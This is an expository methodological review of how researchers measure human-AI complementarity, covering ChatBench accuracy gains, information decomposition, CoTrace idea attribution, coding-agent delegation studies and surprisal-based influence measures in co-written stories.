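GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by an estimated 23. These gains are augmentation in the sense used above, because they compare the pair with the person alone, though Riedl and Weidmann call them synergy. People with low solo ability gained the most, but those with high ability still scored best.

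Whether the pairs also beat the AI depends on how one tests the AI. Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, a news article about the study, gives scores of 71 percent for GPT-4o alone and 39 percent for Llama alone. These match ChatBench's results, as do the models and subjects, so the 667 people very probably come from that dataset. But ChatBench got those scores by making the models reply with a single letter, leaving them no room for working. It also tested them with free-text replies, which is how they answer in a chat. Weighting each subject by its number of questions gives these averages:

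| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, one letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| Together | 78% | 69–73% |

People working with GPT-4o score 7 points above its one-letter score and 9 points below its free-text score. The free-text score is the fair comparison because it comes from the chatbot people were using. People working with Llama do better than people alone or Llama alone on both tests. The raw gains over people alone are well below the estimated 29 and 23 points, so researchers who report estimates from a statistical model should report the raw averages beside them.

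#### Who works well with an AI

People who were better at inferring what others know and think, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better with the AI but no better alone. As examples, Northeastern's article describes some participants who typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question, and others who told the chatbot that they were bad at math and asked for an explanation suited to a 12-year-old.

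Chang and colleagues found a likely mechanism by looking at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but that people got wrong when using it. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36 percent of those conversations. In most of them, the person's first message did not closely restate the question, and people often left out information the AI needed. ChatBench had turned off copy and paste, so participants had to decide what to retype. Perspective-taking may matter less in an office where people can paste in the whole problem. The skill also was not randomly assigned, so people who have it may differ in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

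None of this rules out copying. Ana and Ben could have the same θ and very different values of κ because Ana copies the AI and Ben ignores it. The perspective-taking result is also compatible with copying, since a person who leaves out half the question when asking the AI gets no right answer to copy.

### Splitting information into four parts

Partial information decomposition starts from prediction. If someone knew the person's contribution H and the AI's contribution A, how much would that tell them about the outcome Y? The unit is the bit, the amount one learns from the result of a fair coin toss. The method splits the total into four parts:

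I(H,A;Y) = U_H + U_A + R + S

I(H,A;Y) is the information that H and A together give about Y. U_H is the part available only from the person, and U_A is the part available only from the AI. R is the shared part, which either could supply alone, and S is the joint part, which is available only by knowing both H and A.

Researchers can estimate three quantities from data: the total, the information from the person, I(H;Y) = U_H + R, and the information from the AI, I(A;Y) = U_A + R. Three equations cannot settle four unknowns, so they need a rule for one of the parts. Riedl and Rosas use

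R = min{I(H;Y), I(A;Y)}.

In the simplest examples, H, A and Y are one bit each. H and A are separate coin tosses, except in the second row, where they are always the same.

| Outcome | I(H;Y) | I(A;Y) | Total | U_H | U_A | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y copies the AI's bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H and A hold the same bit, and so does Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Y is 1 when exactly one of H and A is 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

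In the first row, the AI's bit determines the outcome and the person's bit is unrelated to it. In the second, either bit alone is enough, so the other is redundant. The third row is the "exclusive-or", which works like a hallway lamp with a switch at each end that is on when exactly one switch is up. A person who can see only one switch has no idea whether the lamp is on, and neither does an AI that can see only the other, but together they can tell for certain.

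A pair can have high joint information and still do poor work. Suppose each bit records whether one partner got the question right alone, and the pair is right only when exactly one partner was. This is the exclusive-or again, with a full bit of joint information, but the pair fails on every question that both partners could answer. It gets 50 percent right, no better than either partner alone.

Now suppose the pair is right whenever at least one partner is, which raises accuracy to 75 percent. The rule above gives 0.31 bits of shared information and 0.5 bits of joint information, even though the pair could have copied every right answer from one partner or the other. Riedl and Rosas also describe a stricter measure of joint information. For a mathematically equivalent case, they calculate 0.31 bits instead of 0.5. A study that reports joint information therefore has to name its rule, and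 should ideally show that a second rule leads to the same conclusion.

### Gains on questions the AI could not solve

Riedl and Rosas mention that Riedl and Weidmann's study also estimated the four parts directly and found a positive joint part. But their main argument is indirect. They try to show that the other three parts cannot account for the gain, so what remains must be joint.

They argue that the gain does not come from information that only the human has, because people's ability to solve problems alone differs from their ability to solve them with AI, and people improved even on questions that neither they nor the AI could solve alone.

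AI-only information, U_A, can never be larger than I(A;Y). The analysis assumes that I(A;Y) is about zero on questions the AI could not solve alone, so U_A must also be about zero there. People still did better on these questions with the AI than without it, with a coefficient of 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01). If the coefficient is in log-odds, the usual scale for such models, it would raise a 30 percent chance of success to 49 percent. The people who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve, whereas someone who only copied the AI's answers would gain only on the latter.

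Finally, shared information cannot exceed what the person's own answer reveals, which they take to be close to zero on questions that are very hard for people. They add that people switched from a wrong answer to a right one on 17 to 19 percent of the easiest questions and 31 to 38 percent of the hardest.

That last pattern is weak evidence, because people have more wrong answers to fix on hard questions. Suppose people working alone miss 36 percent of the easiest questions and 70 percent of the hardest, and the AI helps them fix half their errors at every level of difficulty. They would then switch from wrong to right on 18 percent of the easiest questions and 35 percent of the hardest, the same rates the study found. Across ChatBench, people corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers.

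#### Could the AI have supplied the answer after all?

The argument holds only if the AI could not have helped by simply giving the answer. But a chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next and depend on how the person asks.

Chang and colleagues asked each model every question 50 times, using the same randomness setting as in the chats. They then looked at conversations where a person working with the model succeeded on a question that the model's free-text answers got right less than 10 percent of the time. In 49 percent of those conversations with GPT-4o, and 43 percent with Llama, the AI had given the person the right answer, so the person could have copied it.

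Some of this may be luck. A model with a 5 percent chance of being right on each reply has about a 14 percent chance of being right at least once in three replies. But Chang and colleagues think the person's wording often helped the AI find an answer it missed when given the standard question. If so, the person contributed something. Researchers who have saved the chats can check by sending each person's opening message to the model another 50 times. If the model is right 40 percent of the time with that message and 4 percent with the standard question, the person's wording helped.

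Riedl and Rosas do not say which test they used to identify the "unsolvable" questions, and this also matters. The AI-alone scores in Northeastern's article come from the one-letter test. If the same test decided which questions counted as unsolvable, the chatbot would answer many of them correctly in ordinary conversation. Llama got 30 percent of high school math questions right when it answered with one letter and 64 percent when it answered in free text. People could then gain on "unsolvable" questions just by copying the chatbot's answers. Those who prompt well would gain on both kinds of question, which would also explain the correlation.

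The algebra also has a problem. U_A + S is the amount that A adds to a prediction of Y when H is already known. If A records whether the AI alone gets the question right, then A never changes on questions the AI always gets wrong. It cannot improve any prediction there, so U_A and S are both zero, and restricting the analysis to these questions removes the joint part together with the AI-only part. If A instead means the AI's replies in the conversation, it does vary, but those replies often contained the right answer, so I(A;Y) is no longer close to zero. The gain of 0.80 is therefore not the lower bound on S that Riedl and Rosas take it to be, though it may well reflect real collaboration.

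#### Could a second attempt or extra time explain it?

ChatBench randomly assigned people to one of two groups. The answer-first group answered each question alone and then again with the AI. The direct-to-AI group used the AI from the start and answered each question once.

Someone who abandons a wrong answer and picks at random among the other three options will be right a third of the time, with or without AI. All the figures on switching from wrong to right come from people who answered twice, so they may include some of these correct guesses.

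The direct-to-AI group shows that second attempts cannot explain most of the overall gain. On high school math with GPT-4o, people scored 41 percent alone, 70 percent with the AI on a single attempt, and 73 percent with the AI after first answering alone. With Llama, the answer-first group scored about 3 points higher than the direct-to-AI group across all subjects. But Riedl and Rosas report a single coefficient for the unsolvable questions rather than one for each group.

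*ChatBench* did not control for extra time. Participants could take as long as they liked, both alone and with the AI, but they had to send the chatbot at least one message per question, which kept them thinking about the question for longer. A control group that reconsidered its answers without AI, for as long as others spent chatting, would have separated the effect of thinking for longer from the AI's help.

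### Does prompted recall count?

Suppose a person cannot remember the formula for the volume of a cone. A chatbot gets the problem wrong but mentions that a cone is a third of a cylinder, and she remembers the rest. Riedl and Rosas would count this as joint information by definition, because the knowledge was in neither her solo answer nor the AI's and appeared only when the two interacted.

This follows if H means her solo answer, but if H means what she knows, then H already included the formula and the chatbot only helped her use it. The definition is also too broad for an experiment, because it would count her recall as joint even if she would have remembered the formula after another minute of thought and just happened to be chatting with the AI during that minute.

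A better approach is to test whether the AI's words caused the gain. One group could use the chatbot while another gets a fixed note, such as "Write down everything you know about this problem, then answer again." If the note works equally well, the gain came from being made to try again.

Prompted recall counts in favor of complementarity, because the AI helps the person use their own knowledge instead of supplying the answer. It is poor evidence for the stronger claim that the pair produced something neither partner had, so researchers should report it separately where they can.

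### What data each method needs

To use the item response model, researchers must randomly assign each person some questions to answer alone and others to answer with the AI. Different people must also answer some of the same questions, because otherwise low scores could reflect either hard questions or a weak group. ChatBench gave each participant 12 questions, 3 to answer alone and 9 with the AI.

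People in the direct-to-AI group gave very few solo answers. With three answers, the standard error of a person's raw score can be as high as 29 points, so the model's estimate has to depend heavily on the group average. With 25 answers, the standard error is at most 10 points. A study of why some people work better with AI than others needs more solo answers per person than a study of average gains.

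For every case, information decomposition requires the correct answer, the person's answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer alone, and the final answer. Researchers can use the same data to sort cases into the eight patterns that Campagner and colleagues use, including a right final answer after both partners were wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this pattern can occur only if the person rejects an answer that both partners gave, which Campagner and colleagues associate with extreme distrust of AI. Open-ended questions, or those with more options, are a better test of whether a pair can work out something new.

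The method also needs many cases, because unrelated variables look connected in small samples. If H, A and Y can each take four values, there are 64 possible combinations. By a standard approximation, 1,000 cases of random noise would appear to contain about 0.03 bits of information, and more than half of that would be counted in the joint part. Riedl and Rosas recommend correcting for this bias and comparing the result with shuffled data, where shuffling has removed any real connection. They also suggest running the code on cases with known answers, such as the exclusive-or.

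For either method, researchers should ask the AI each question many times, in the same format that participants will use. An AI that fails a question once might still answer it correctly 40 percent of the time, but after 50 failures in a row, its chance of success is probably below 6 percent. Researchers should also save every conversation to check whether the AI had already given the participant the solution.

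## Tracing who introduced each idea in a conversation

A saved conversation can show whether the AI gave away the answer, and it also records who first proposed each idea that ended up in the work. Idea attribution, the third of the four senses of complementarity, relies on that record.

Design researchers had a way to trace ideas in human teams' conversations before chatbots became common. *Enhancing user creativity* (2021) describes *linkography*, which splits a design conversation into small "moves" and links each one to earlier and later moves. Newer methods do much the same for chats with an AI, usually with an LLM judge labeling the conversation.

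### A conversation with three requirements

Maya runs a tenants' group. She asks a chatbot to write a one-page invitation to a meeting. The chatbot writes a draft and adds a reply-by date, noting that the invitation needs one. The draft opens with two paragraphs of the group's history, so Maya asks for the purpose of the meeting to come first. The chatbot rewrites the draft.

A coder would attribute the ideas in five steps:

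1. **Choose the unit.** In this case it is the requirement, a condition that the invitation has to meet and that a reader could check with a yes or no.
2. **Extract the units.** There are three: one page, a reply date, and purpose first.
3. **Link each unit to the turns behind it.** "Purpose first" goes back to Maya's second message, but also to the draft that annoyed her.
4. **Label each link.** Maya's request is a direct contribution, while the draft had indirect influence.
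5. **Add up the shares.**

| Requirement | Who stated it | What prompted it | Maya | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page | Maya | | 1 | 0 |
| Reply date | Chatbot | | 0 | 1 |
| Purpose first | Maya | Chatbot's draft | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **2** | **1.5** |

If only direct contributions count, the chatbot's share is 1/3, or 33 percent. If its prompting of the third requirement also counts, at half weight, the share is 1.5/3.5, or 43 percent. At full weight, it is 50 percent. The half weight is illustrative, and the transcript doesn't determine the right weight, so a careful study reports its result at several weights.

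The weight also has to apply when a person prompts the AI's idea. Maya's request for an invitation led the chatbot to add a reply date. If she gets half a point for that too, the chatbot's share falls to 1.5/4, or 38 percent. Studies that give credit for prompting only to the AI will overstate its role.

The choice of unit can matter even more than the weight. Maya and the chatbot each took two turns, so the chatbot's share is 50 percent when counting turns, but nearly 100 percent when counting characters in the finished invitation. Some researchers use a smaller unit, the *action*, which is one thing a speaker does within a message, such as asking a question or proposing a change. Actions show how each party behaved, but the coder still has to connect them to ideas or requirements to find out whose ideas shaped the result.

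### How CoTrace automates the procedure

Kim and colleagues built a program called CoTrace that carries out all five steps with LLM judges. It represents a goal as a pair,

g = (o, R)

where o is the desired outcome, such as "a full-day Manhattan itinerary", and R is the set of requirements for it, such as "include a rest stop after lunch". Broad goals can contain narrower ones, such as a plan for the afternoon. Each action also gets a role. A *shaper* action proposes goals, ideas or requirements, an *executor* action carries them out, and anything else counts as "other".

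The program has four stages:

1. **Outcomes and actions.** A language model reads the conversation four turns at a time and splits every message into actions. It gives each action a role and ties it to an outcome.
2. **Requirements.** For each outcome, a judge lists the requirements and records when someone created, revised or deleted them. A requirement has to be mandatory, directly stated, impossible to swap for something else, and checkable with a yes or no.
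3. **Influence.** The program uses embeddings to find earlier turns that resemble the one where the requirement appeared, keeping those with a similarity of at least 0.5 (identical texts score 1). The judge then labels each action in those turns as a direct connection, an implicit connection or no connection.
4. **Contribution.** The program converts the labels into scores and adds them up.

An implicit connection scores 1 to 3 and a direct one 4 or 5. Actions in the turn where the requirement first appears get the full 5. The contribution of speaker p, in role ρ, to requirement r is then

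M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where I(a → r) is the score of action a, and the sum runs over all of p's actions that have role ρ.

Suppose each contribution in Maya's chat is a single action. Maya gets 5 points for each of her two requirements, and the chatbot gets 5 for the reply date and between 1 and 3 for the draft. If we ignore roles for now and leave out the later work of carrying out the requirements, the chatbot's share of the points is between 6/16 and 8/18, or 38 to 44 percent.

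Adding up scores across actions favors long messages. If the judge splits the draft into three actions and scores each one 2, the chatbot gets 6 points for prompting a requirement, while Maya gets 5 for stating it. The chatbot's share rises to 52 percent, though the conversation hasn't changed. One remedy is to keep only the highest score in each turn. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses a similar rule, but it traces influence from scores inside the model and can explain only the AI's turns.

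CoTrace's instructions classify drafting text as execution, and the formula counts an action's influence under that action's role. The draft that led Maya to "purpose first" therefore adds to the chatbot's execution total, not its goal-shaping total, and the chatbot's share of goal-shaping is back to one third. A goal-shaping share from CoTrace leaves out most of the influence that drafts have on goals.

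Two more rules limit what the program can find. The similarity cutoff will miss an influence that used quite different words, such as an analogy that gave someone an idea. The judge is also not allowed to treat content itself as a requirement, so if an AI supplies an essay's thesis by writing it into a draft, that contribution counts as execution too.

### How far to trust the labels

One of the paper's authors checked a sample of labels from 37 conversations by hand and judged 96.6 percent of 181 goals, 92.2 percent of 167 requirements and 95.1 percent of 184 influence labels to be valid. These figures cover only what the program extracted, so a requirement it missed could not count as an error.

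Some of the judge's mistakes probably also skewed the AI's measured share. Of the 13 faulty requirements, 8 were parts of the output that the judge had mistaken for conditions the output had to meet. Since the AI writes most of the output, this probably inflates the AI's share. Of the 9 faulty influence labels, 6 credited the wrong party. In some of these, the user had named a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirement, but the judge gave the main credit to the user, which deflates the AI's share. It is unclear whether the two biases roughly cancel.

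Kim and colleagues tested how much labeling errors affect their results by deliberately corrupting the labels, 300 times at each error rate. With 30 percent of labels wrong, the AI's share of goal-shaping changed by only 0.7 points and its share of execution by 5 points. The main findings held in every run, except for the growth of the AI's indirect influence over a conversation, which held in 86 percent. This is reassuring about random errors but not about a consistently biased judge, because such errors don't average out.

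Kim and colleagues also ran a harder test, replacing the default judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with other models. They matched each model's requirements with GPT-5.2's and measured the overlap in the actions behind them. The overlap was 70 percent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but only 28 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Llama found 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2 and traced 77 percent of them to the AI, compared with 37 percent for GPT-5.2. Using a small model as the judge could therefore roughly double the AI's apparent contribution.

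When every judge received the same list of requirements and only had to label influence, they ranked conversations in a similar order by how much the user had shaped the goals. The rank correlation with GPT-5.2, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.84 for Claude and 0.63 for the small Llama. Judges who agree on the order can still disagree about how much the user contributed. Researchers who want to report that "the AI contributed 20 percent" should therefore run a second strong judge on a sample of conversations, from the first stage onward, and report both judges' shares.

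### What 638 conversations showed

Kim and colleagues analyzed 638 English-language conversations from five commercial chat services, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI systems accounted for 11 to 26 percent of the goal-shaping but 96 to 99 percent of the execution.

The AI contributed more to specific requirements than to overall aims, and it was more active in technical work. In data analysis, it eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Many of its additions were details such as technical constraints, assumptions about the computer that would run the code, and checks for correctness.

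The sample excluded conversations of fewer than eight messages, so these figures don't cover people who pasted in an assignment, copied the answer and left. The AI's share could be much higher among all users.

After the opening turns, users stated more and more requirements that the AI had influenced. To see how this happened, one author read pairs of prompting and resulting actions and described 11 recurring patterns, which fall into four groups. The researchers then sorted 60 randomly chosen requirements by hand:

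| What prompted the requirement | Stated by the user | Stated by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A draft, a plan or background material | 18 | 2 |
| A broad aim or a half-expressed preference | 4 | 14 |
| A question, a set of options or an invitation to go on | 3 | 11 |
| A problem in the work | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** | **30** |

AI systems mostly influenced people by showing them something, while people mostly influenced the AI by leaving something unspecified. Maya's third requirement is of the most common type on the user's side, which CoTrace's goal-shaping share tends to leave out.

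How much credit the AI deserves for such prompting is debatable. A draft can influence a person whether its flaws provoke a correction or its strengths inspire an idea. Maya may have wanted the purpose first all along and assumed that nobody would write it any other way, in which case the draft revealed her preference but did not create it. Before giving the AI much credit, a coder could separate requirements that fix a fault in the draft from those that build on something good in it.

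In a small study that was mainly about how users perceive their own contributions, ten people planned one trip with a chatbot and another with a human partner. Indirect influence made up 25.3 percent of the influential utterances with the chatbot and 14.8 percent with the human partner. Who led varied more in human pairs, where one partner's share of the goal-shaping ranged from 7 to 100 percent, compared with 36 to 92 percent in the chatbot sessions. These differences are tentative at best because the study had only five human pairs.

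### Agents that act without saying why

The AI's share of the requirements looks very different when the AI is an agent, a system that can take actions such as running code or editing a file by itself. Kim and colleagues compared their chat logs with logs of people working with agents. This time they counted simply who created each requirement:

| Task | Share created by a chatbot | Share created by an agent |
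|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

Agents appear to leave much more of the goal-setting to people, but the two sets of logs also involved different users and different AI models. In addition, CoTrace counts only what somebody says. If an agent picks a statistical test and runs it without comment, CoTrace records this as execution, even though the choice of test may determine the result.

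A simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests that at least part of the gap arises because assistants act without messaging the user. AI models played both the user and the assistant on the same tasks. In one version, the assistant could act at any time, and in the other, it had to send a message before every action. Assistants contributed directly to 24.5 percent of the requirements in the first version and 42.9 percent in the second. In the first version, 70.8 percent of the assistants' messages reported work they had already finished.

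The rule also lengthened the average conversation from 13.7 turns to 17.0, so it probably changed what the pair did as well as what they put into words. Still, researchers who study agents should code the files and commands along with the messages, because coding only the messages will make the most independent systems appear to have the least influence.

How people ask also affects how much the assistant contributes. In a second simulation, the assistants created 31 percent of the requirements when the simulated user behaved normally, 51 percent when the user asked more open questions and invited suggestions, and 70 percent when the user was vague about what they wanted. The overall rise of 39 points probably exaggerates the effect of vagueness, which was smaller within each setting (32 points in chat and 18 with agents). A language model simulating an unsure user also may not behave much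 like a person who is unsure.

The number of requirements in a session had essentially no correlation with the quality of the output. The final output met 75 percent of the assistants' requirements and 63 percent of the users'. However, the assistants had carried out about a third of their own requirements in the same turn that they announced them, as when an AI says "this needs a reply date" while adding one. Such requirements partly describe the AI's own work, and without them the assistants' figure drops to 61.5 percent.

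### What coarser measures can and can't show

Tracing requirements is slow to set up and depends heavily on the judge, so many studies use something simpler.

One option is to label what each turn does instead of the ideas it contains. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl had 331 people write a marketing campaign for a fictional company that sells lab-grown meat. Some worked with a standard assistant, and others with one that had a profile of their personality, skills and working style. A language model labeled a turn "act" if it requested or delivered a specific output, and "coordinate" if it discussed strategy or direction. A turn could have both labels, and 96 percent of turns had at least one.

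The personalized assistant acted more and coordinated less than the standard one, while its users asked for fewer outputs and discussed direction more. An LLM judge also scored their campaigns 0.59 points higher on a ten-point scale. Kelley and colleagues conclude that personalization put the user in a better position to guide the conversation.

That may be right, but the labels can't show whose ideas went into the campaign. "Give me ten slogans" and "write a slogan about animal welfare aimed at parents" are both "act" turns, though only the second contributes an idea from the user. This kind of coding suits researchers who want to see how roles shift over thousands of conversations and don't need to assign credit.

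Another option is to count edits and characters. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an AI agent. Each pair had 40 minutes to create ads for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace with a chat window. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit the finished ad. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had until afterward, though most people with an AI partner guessed correctly.

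Ju and Aral measured delegation as the partner's share of the characters typed into the ad. If the participant typed 420 characters and the partner 580, delegation was 58 percent. In human pairs the average has to be 50 percent, because the two partners' shares add up to 100. People with an AI partner delegated 58 percent on average.

People with an AI partner also made 62 percent fewer edits to the text themselves than people in human pairs. But they sent 62 percent more messages, and the share of their messages that concerned the task was 25 percent higher. Much of their contribution had moved from the ad to the chat, so counting only edits would understate it.

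The delegation measure can similarly miss who introduced an idea. If a participant dictates a headline in the chat and the AI types it, every character counts as the AI's. The measure also attributes text to the AI when more than ten characters appear at once, so it may count a sentence that a participant pastes in as the AI's. Participants in the AI group who delegated more produced better-rated text and slightly fewer ads, but they chose how much to delegate, so delegation may not have caused these differences.

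Ju and Aral call the AI a "partial substitute" for a second human collaborator, not for the participant. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show what the AI added to one person's output or what part of that output it replaced.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their work with coding agents. In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the programmer kept. Yet the most common type of user in those sessions was the "expert nitpicker", the paper's term for someone who holds a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent. Across all sessions, users pushed back in nearly half of their turns.

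In another 25 percent of sessions, the human wrote every line of the code that was kept. The agent gets no credit for these sessions under a line count, although it may have explained the existing code or found the bug. Counting lines or characters can therefore overstate or understate the agent's contribution.

### Is it replacement if the AI does nearly all the execution?

A person can make most of the contributions to the goals while the AI does almost all the work, because each share is calculated from a different total. Suppose a conversation contains 10 contributions to the goals, 8 of them the person's, and 90 acts of execution, 87 of them the AI's. The person made 80 percent of the contributions to the goals, 3 percent of those to execution and 11 percent of the two combined. All three figures are correct, so a writer could report only the one that supports their case.

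The same split appears at a much larger scale in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzes about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Unlike a count of stated requirements, a count of decisions can include choices that the agent never announced. However, Anthropic acknowledges that these sessions may be too long and complex for human coders to check the classifier's answers.

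If the person would otherwise have written the code, the AI has replaced her in that part of the job, even if she set all the goals. That doesn't necessarily make her contribution less valuable. Anthropic argues that coding agents are not substituting for knowledge of the subject, because users the classifier rated as novices had a clearly verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or above.

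That comparison shows that knowledge still matters when people use the agent. Showing that the agent complements knowledge would also require measuring the gap between novices and experts without the agent. Experts presumably did better without it too, perhaps by a wider margin. In the Argentine experiment described earlier, AI shrank the gap between more and less educated people, though the more educated still did better. Anthropic's figures are also somewhat circular, because an AI model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript.

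It is harder to tell whether the AI replaced the person's *ideas*, because a transcript contains only what was said, not what the person would have said. The chatbot mentioned a reply date first, so a coder gives it the point. But the chatbot replaced Maya's idea if she would have remembered the date ten minutes later, and added an idea if she would have forgotten.

In Kim and colleagues' data, some kinds of requirement in programming and data analysis came mostly from the AI, while in writing and planning the two parties' requirements largely overlapped. But even in technical work, a requirement that only the AI stated may not be an idea it added. A programmer working alone seldom says that her code must handle an empty file; she just writes code that does. When an agent states that requirement, it may be replacing something she used to do without saying so.

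Researchers can find out which ideas people already had by asking them to list their requirements before they open the chat. Suppose Maya had listed eight, and the chatbot then stated five, three of which were already on her list. A direct count would attribute five ideas to the chatbot, but only two were new to her. Writing the list could change how people use the chatbot, so researchers should ask only a randomly chosen half of the participants to do it.

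The list will still miss ideas people would have had while working. A stronger design has a separate, randomly chosen group do the whole task without AI. Researchers can then check how often that group's finished work meets each kind of requirement the AI tends to introduce. If 80 percent of the invitations written without AI include a reply date, the chatbot's suggestion mostly replaced something people would have done anyway. If only 10 percent do, the suggestion usually added something people would have left out.

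## Measuring influence from the text itself

CoTrace relies on a language model to judge what counts as an idea and who prompted it. Other researchers calculate influence from the words alone, using either how predictable each turn is or how much of the finished text repeats what one party wrote. These methods also address idea attribution, but they measure wording, which is only a proxy for ideas.

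### Surprisal, novelty and resonance

Surprisal takes the probability that a language model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word) and converts it into bits:

s(w) = −log₂ p(w | everything before w)

A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. After "once upon a", the word "time" has almost no surprisal, while "dentist" has a lot.

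Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, use surprisal to study stories that two writers compose in alternating turns. They adapted three measures from an analysis of speeches in the French Revolution. Let T be a turn, C the story before it and F the partner's next turn. S(T | C) is the average surprisal per token of T given C, and S(T) is the same average with no context at all. Then

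novelty = S(T | C) − S(T)

transience = S(F | C, T) − S(F | C)

resonance = novelty − transience

Novelty is how far a turn departs from what came before. Subtracting S(T) keeps a writer from scoring as novel just for using rare words. Transience is how little the turn helps predict the next one. The earlier story C appears in both terms of transience, so a turn gets no credit for information the story already contained.

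Suppose a story follows a girl through a forest. One writer adds a talking suitcase, and the partner's next turn has the suitcase complain about the damp. In another version, the writer just describes the trees. With invented values in bits per token:

| | Adds a suitcase | Describes the trees |
|---|---|---|
| S(T) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| S(T given C) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| **Novelty** | **−1.0** | **−3.0** |
| S(F given C) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
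| S(F given C and T) | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| **Transience** | **−1.5** | **−0.3** |
| **Resonance** | **+0.5** | **−2.7** |

Novelty and transience are usually negative because context usually makes text easier to predict. A value closer to zero is therefore higher. The suitcase has higher novelty (−1.0 against −3.0) and lower transience (−1.5 against −0.3), and both differences raise its resonance.

These figures are easier to compare as percentages. The story so far explains 1.0/5.0, or 20 percent, of the suitcase turn, and 60 percent of the turn about trees. The suitcase turn removes 1.5/4.0, or 37.5 percent, of the next turn's surprisal. Fundal and his coauthors call this last figure uptake.

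The same three names mean different things in other papers, even ones by the same researchers. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen, 2025) uses raw surprisal with nothing subtracted, so its values are positive, although the printed formula omits the minus sign needed to make them positive. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (Fundal and Bizzoni, 2026) subtracts a baseline but leaves the earlier story out of transience. It also describes people's transience of −1.034 as slightly higher than the models' −0.676. It is actually lower, which means that people's turns did more to make the next turn predictable. Readers should check the formula before comparing any two numbers.

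### Three kinds of writing pair

The 2026 comparison covers 36 stories by two people, 97 by a person and an AI, and 80 by two copies of the same AI. All writers got the same instructions, and turns averaged 26 to 28 words. The AI writers were four models from different companies.

In the mixed pairs, the story so far explained 30 percent of the information in people's turns and 53 percent in the models' turns. People's turns also had more uptake. They reduced the next turn's surprisal by 30 percent, compared with 12 percent for the models' turns. Fundal and colleagues conclude that people introduce material that lasts, while models elaborate on it.

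In one of their examples, a person writes that a blue whale changes shape and climbs onto land. That turn has a novelty of −0.69 and a resonance of +1.33. The model's reply, about her lighter body and her flippers on the rocks, has a novelty of −3.60 and a resonance of −3.31. Some of the uptake is only grammatical, though, because the person's turn broke off at "her" and the model's reply began with "massive body".

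#### What the human pairs add

Any two writers differ somewhat, so a gap between a person and an AI means little without the usual gap between two people for comparison. The partners' average novelty differed by 0.83 bits per token in human-AI pairs, 0.36 in human pairs and 0.21 in AI pairs. The division of roles is therefore much sharper in human-AI pairs than in human pairs.

The human pairs also show where the difference in uptake comes from:

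| Uptake of | When a person replies | When an AI replies |
|---|---|---|
| a person's turn | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| an AI's turn | 12.0% | 38.4% |

In the mixed pairs, uptake is 30.0 when a person writes the turn and an AI replies, and 12.0 when an AI writes and a person replies. The whole 18-point gap comes from who replies. Having an AI reply raises uptake by 19.6 points, averaged over both kinds of writer. Having a person write the turn *lowers* it by 1.6 points, averaged over both kinds of replier. A researcher with only the mixed pairs would wrongly credit the gap to the person's ideas, because the writer and the replier change together in those pairs. AI partners follow people closely, and they follow other AIs even more closely.

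People in mixed pairs introduced less predictable material, and it shaped the next turn, but much of that influence came from having a compliant partner. The study also did not randomly assign people to human or AI partners. The human pairs came from a separate recruitment round at a Danish university, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

#### The museum stories

The 2025 study took place over nine days at a science museum in Denmark. Visitors at three stations took turns writing a story with GPT-4o, and each newcomer continued where the last one had stopped. Each station started a new story every morning, for a total of 27 stories and 3,230 interactions. Visitors' turns had higher novelty and resonance than the model's. They also covered a wider range of meanings than the turns of a second AI that replaced the visitors in a simulation.

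These results are weaker evidence that people's material lasted. Most newcomers did not read the earlier pages, and someone who hasn't read a story will naturally depart from it. The stories also had hundreds of different visitors, which would widen their range even if no individual was adventurous. By the study's measure, visitors' turns also had higher transience than the model's, meaning the text after them was harder to predict. Their higher resonance therefore came entirely from their higher novelty.

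In the museum paper, Fundal and colleagues argue that higher human transience rules out the simpler explanation that the AI merely continues what visitors write. They had no human pairs to test this against, and the later comparison suggests that the simpler explanation was largely right.

#### Do surprising turns stick?

The museum paper and Fundal and Bizzoni both report that more novel turns have more resonance, and interpret this as a sign that surprising material persists. Most of that relationship follows from the definition of resonance, which is novelty minus transience. Even if novelty had no connection with uptake, one extra bit of novelty would come with one extra bit of resonance. Only a slope above 1 would show that surprising turns have more influence on what follows. The slopes were 0.97 for people and 0.84 for the AI in the museum, and 0.94 and 0.84 in the other study, so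 surprising turns had, if anything, slightly less influence.

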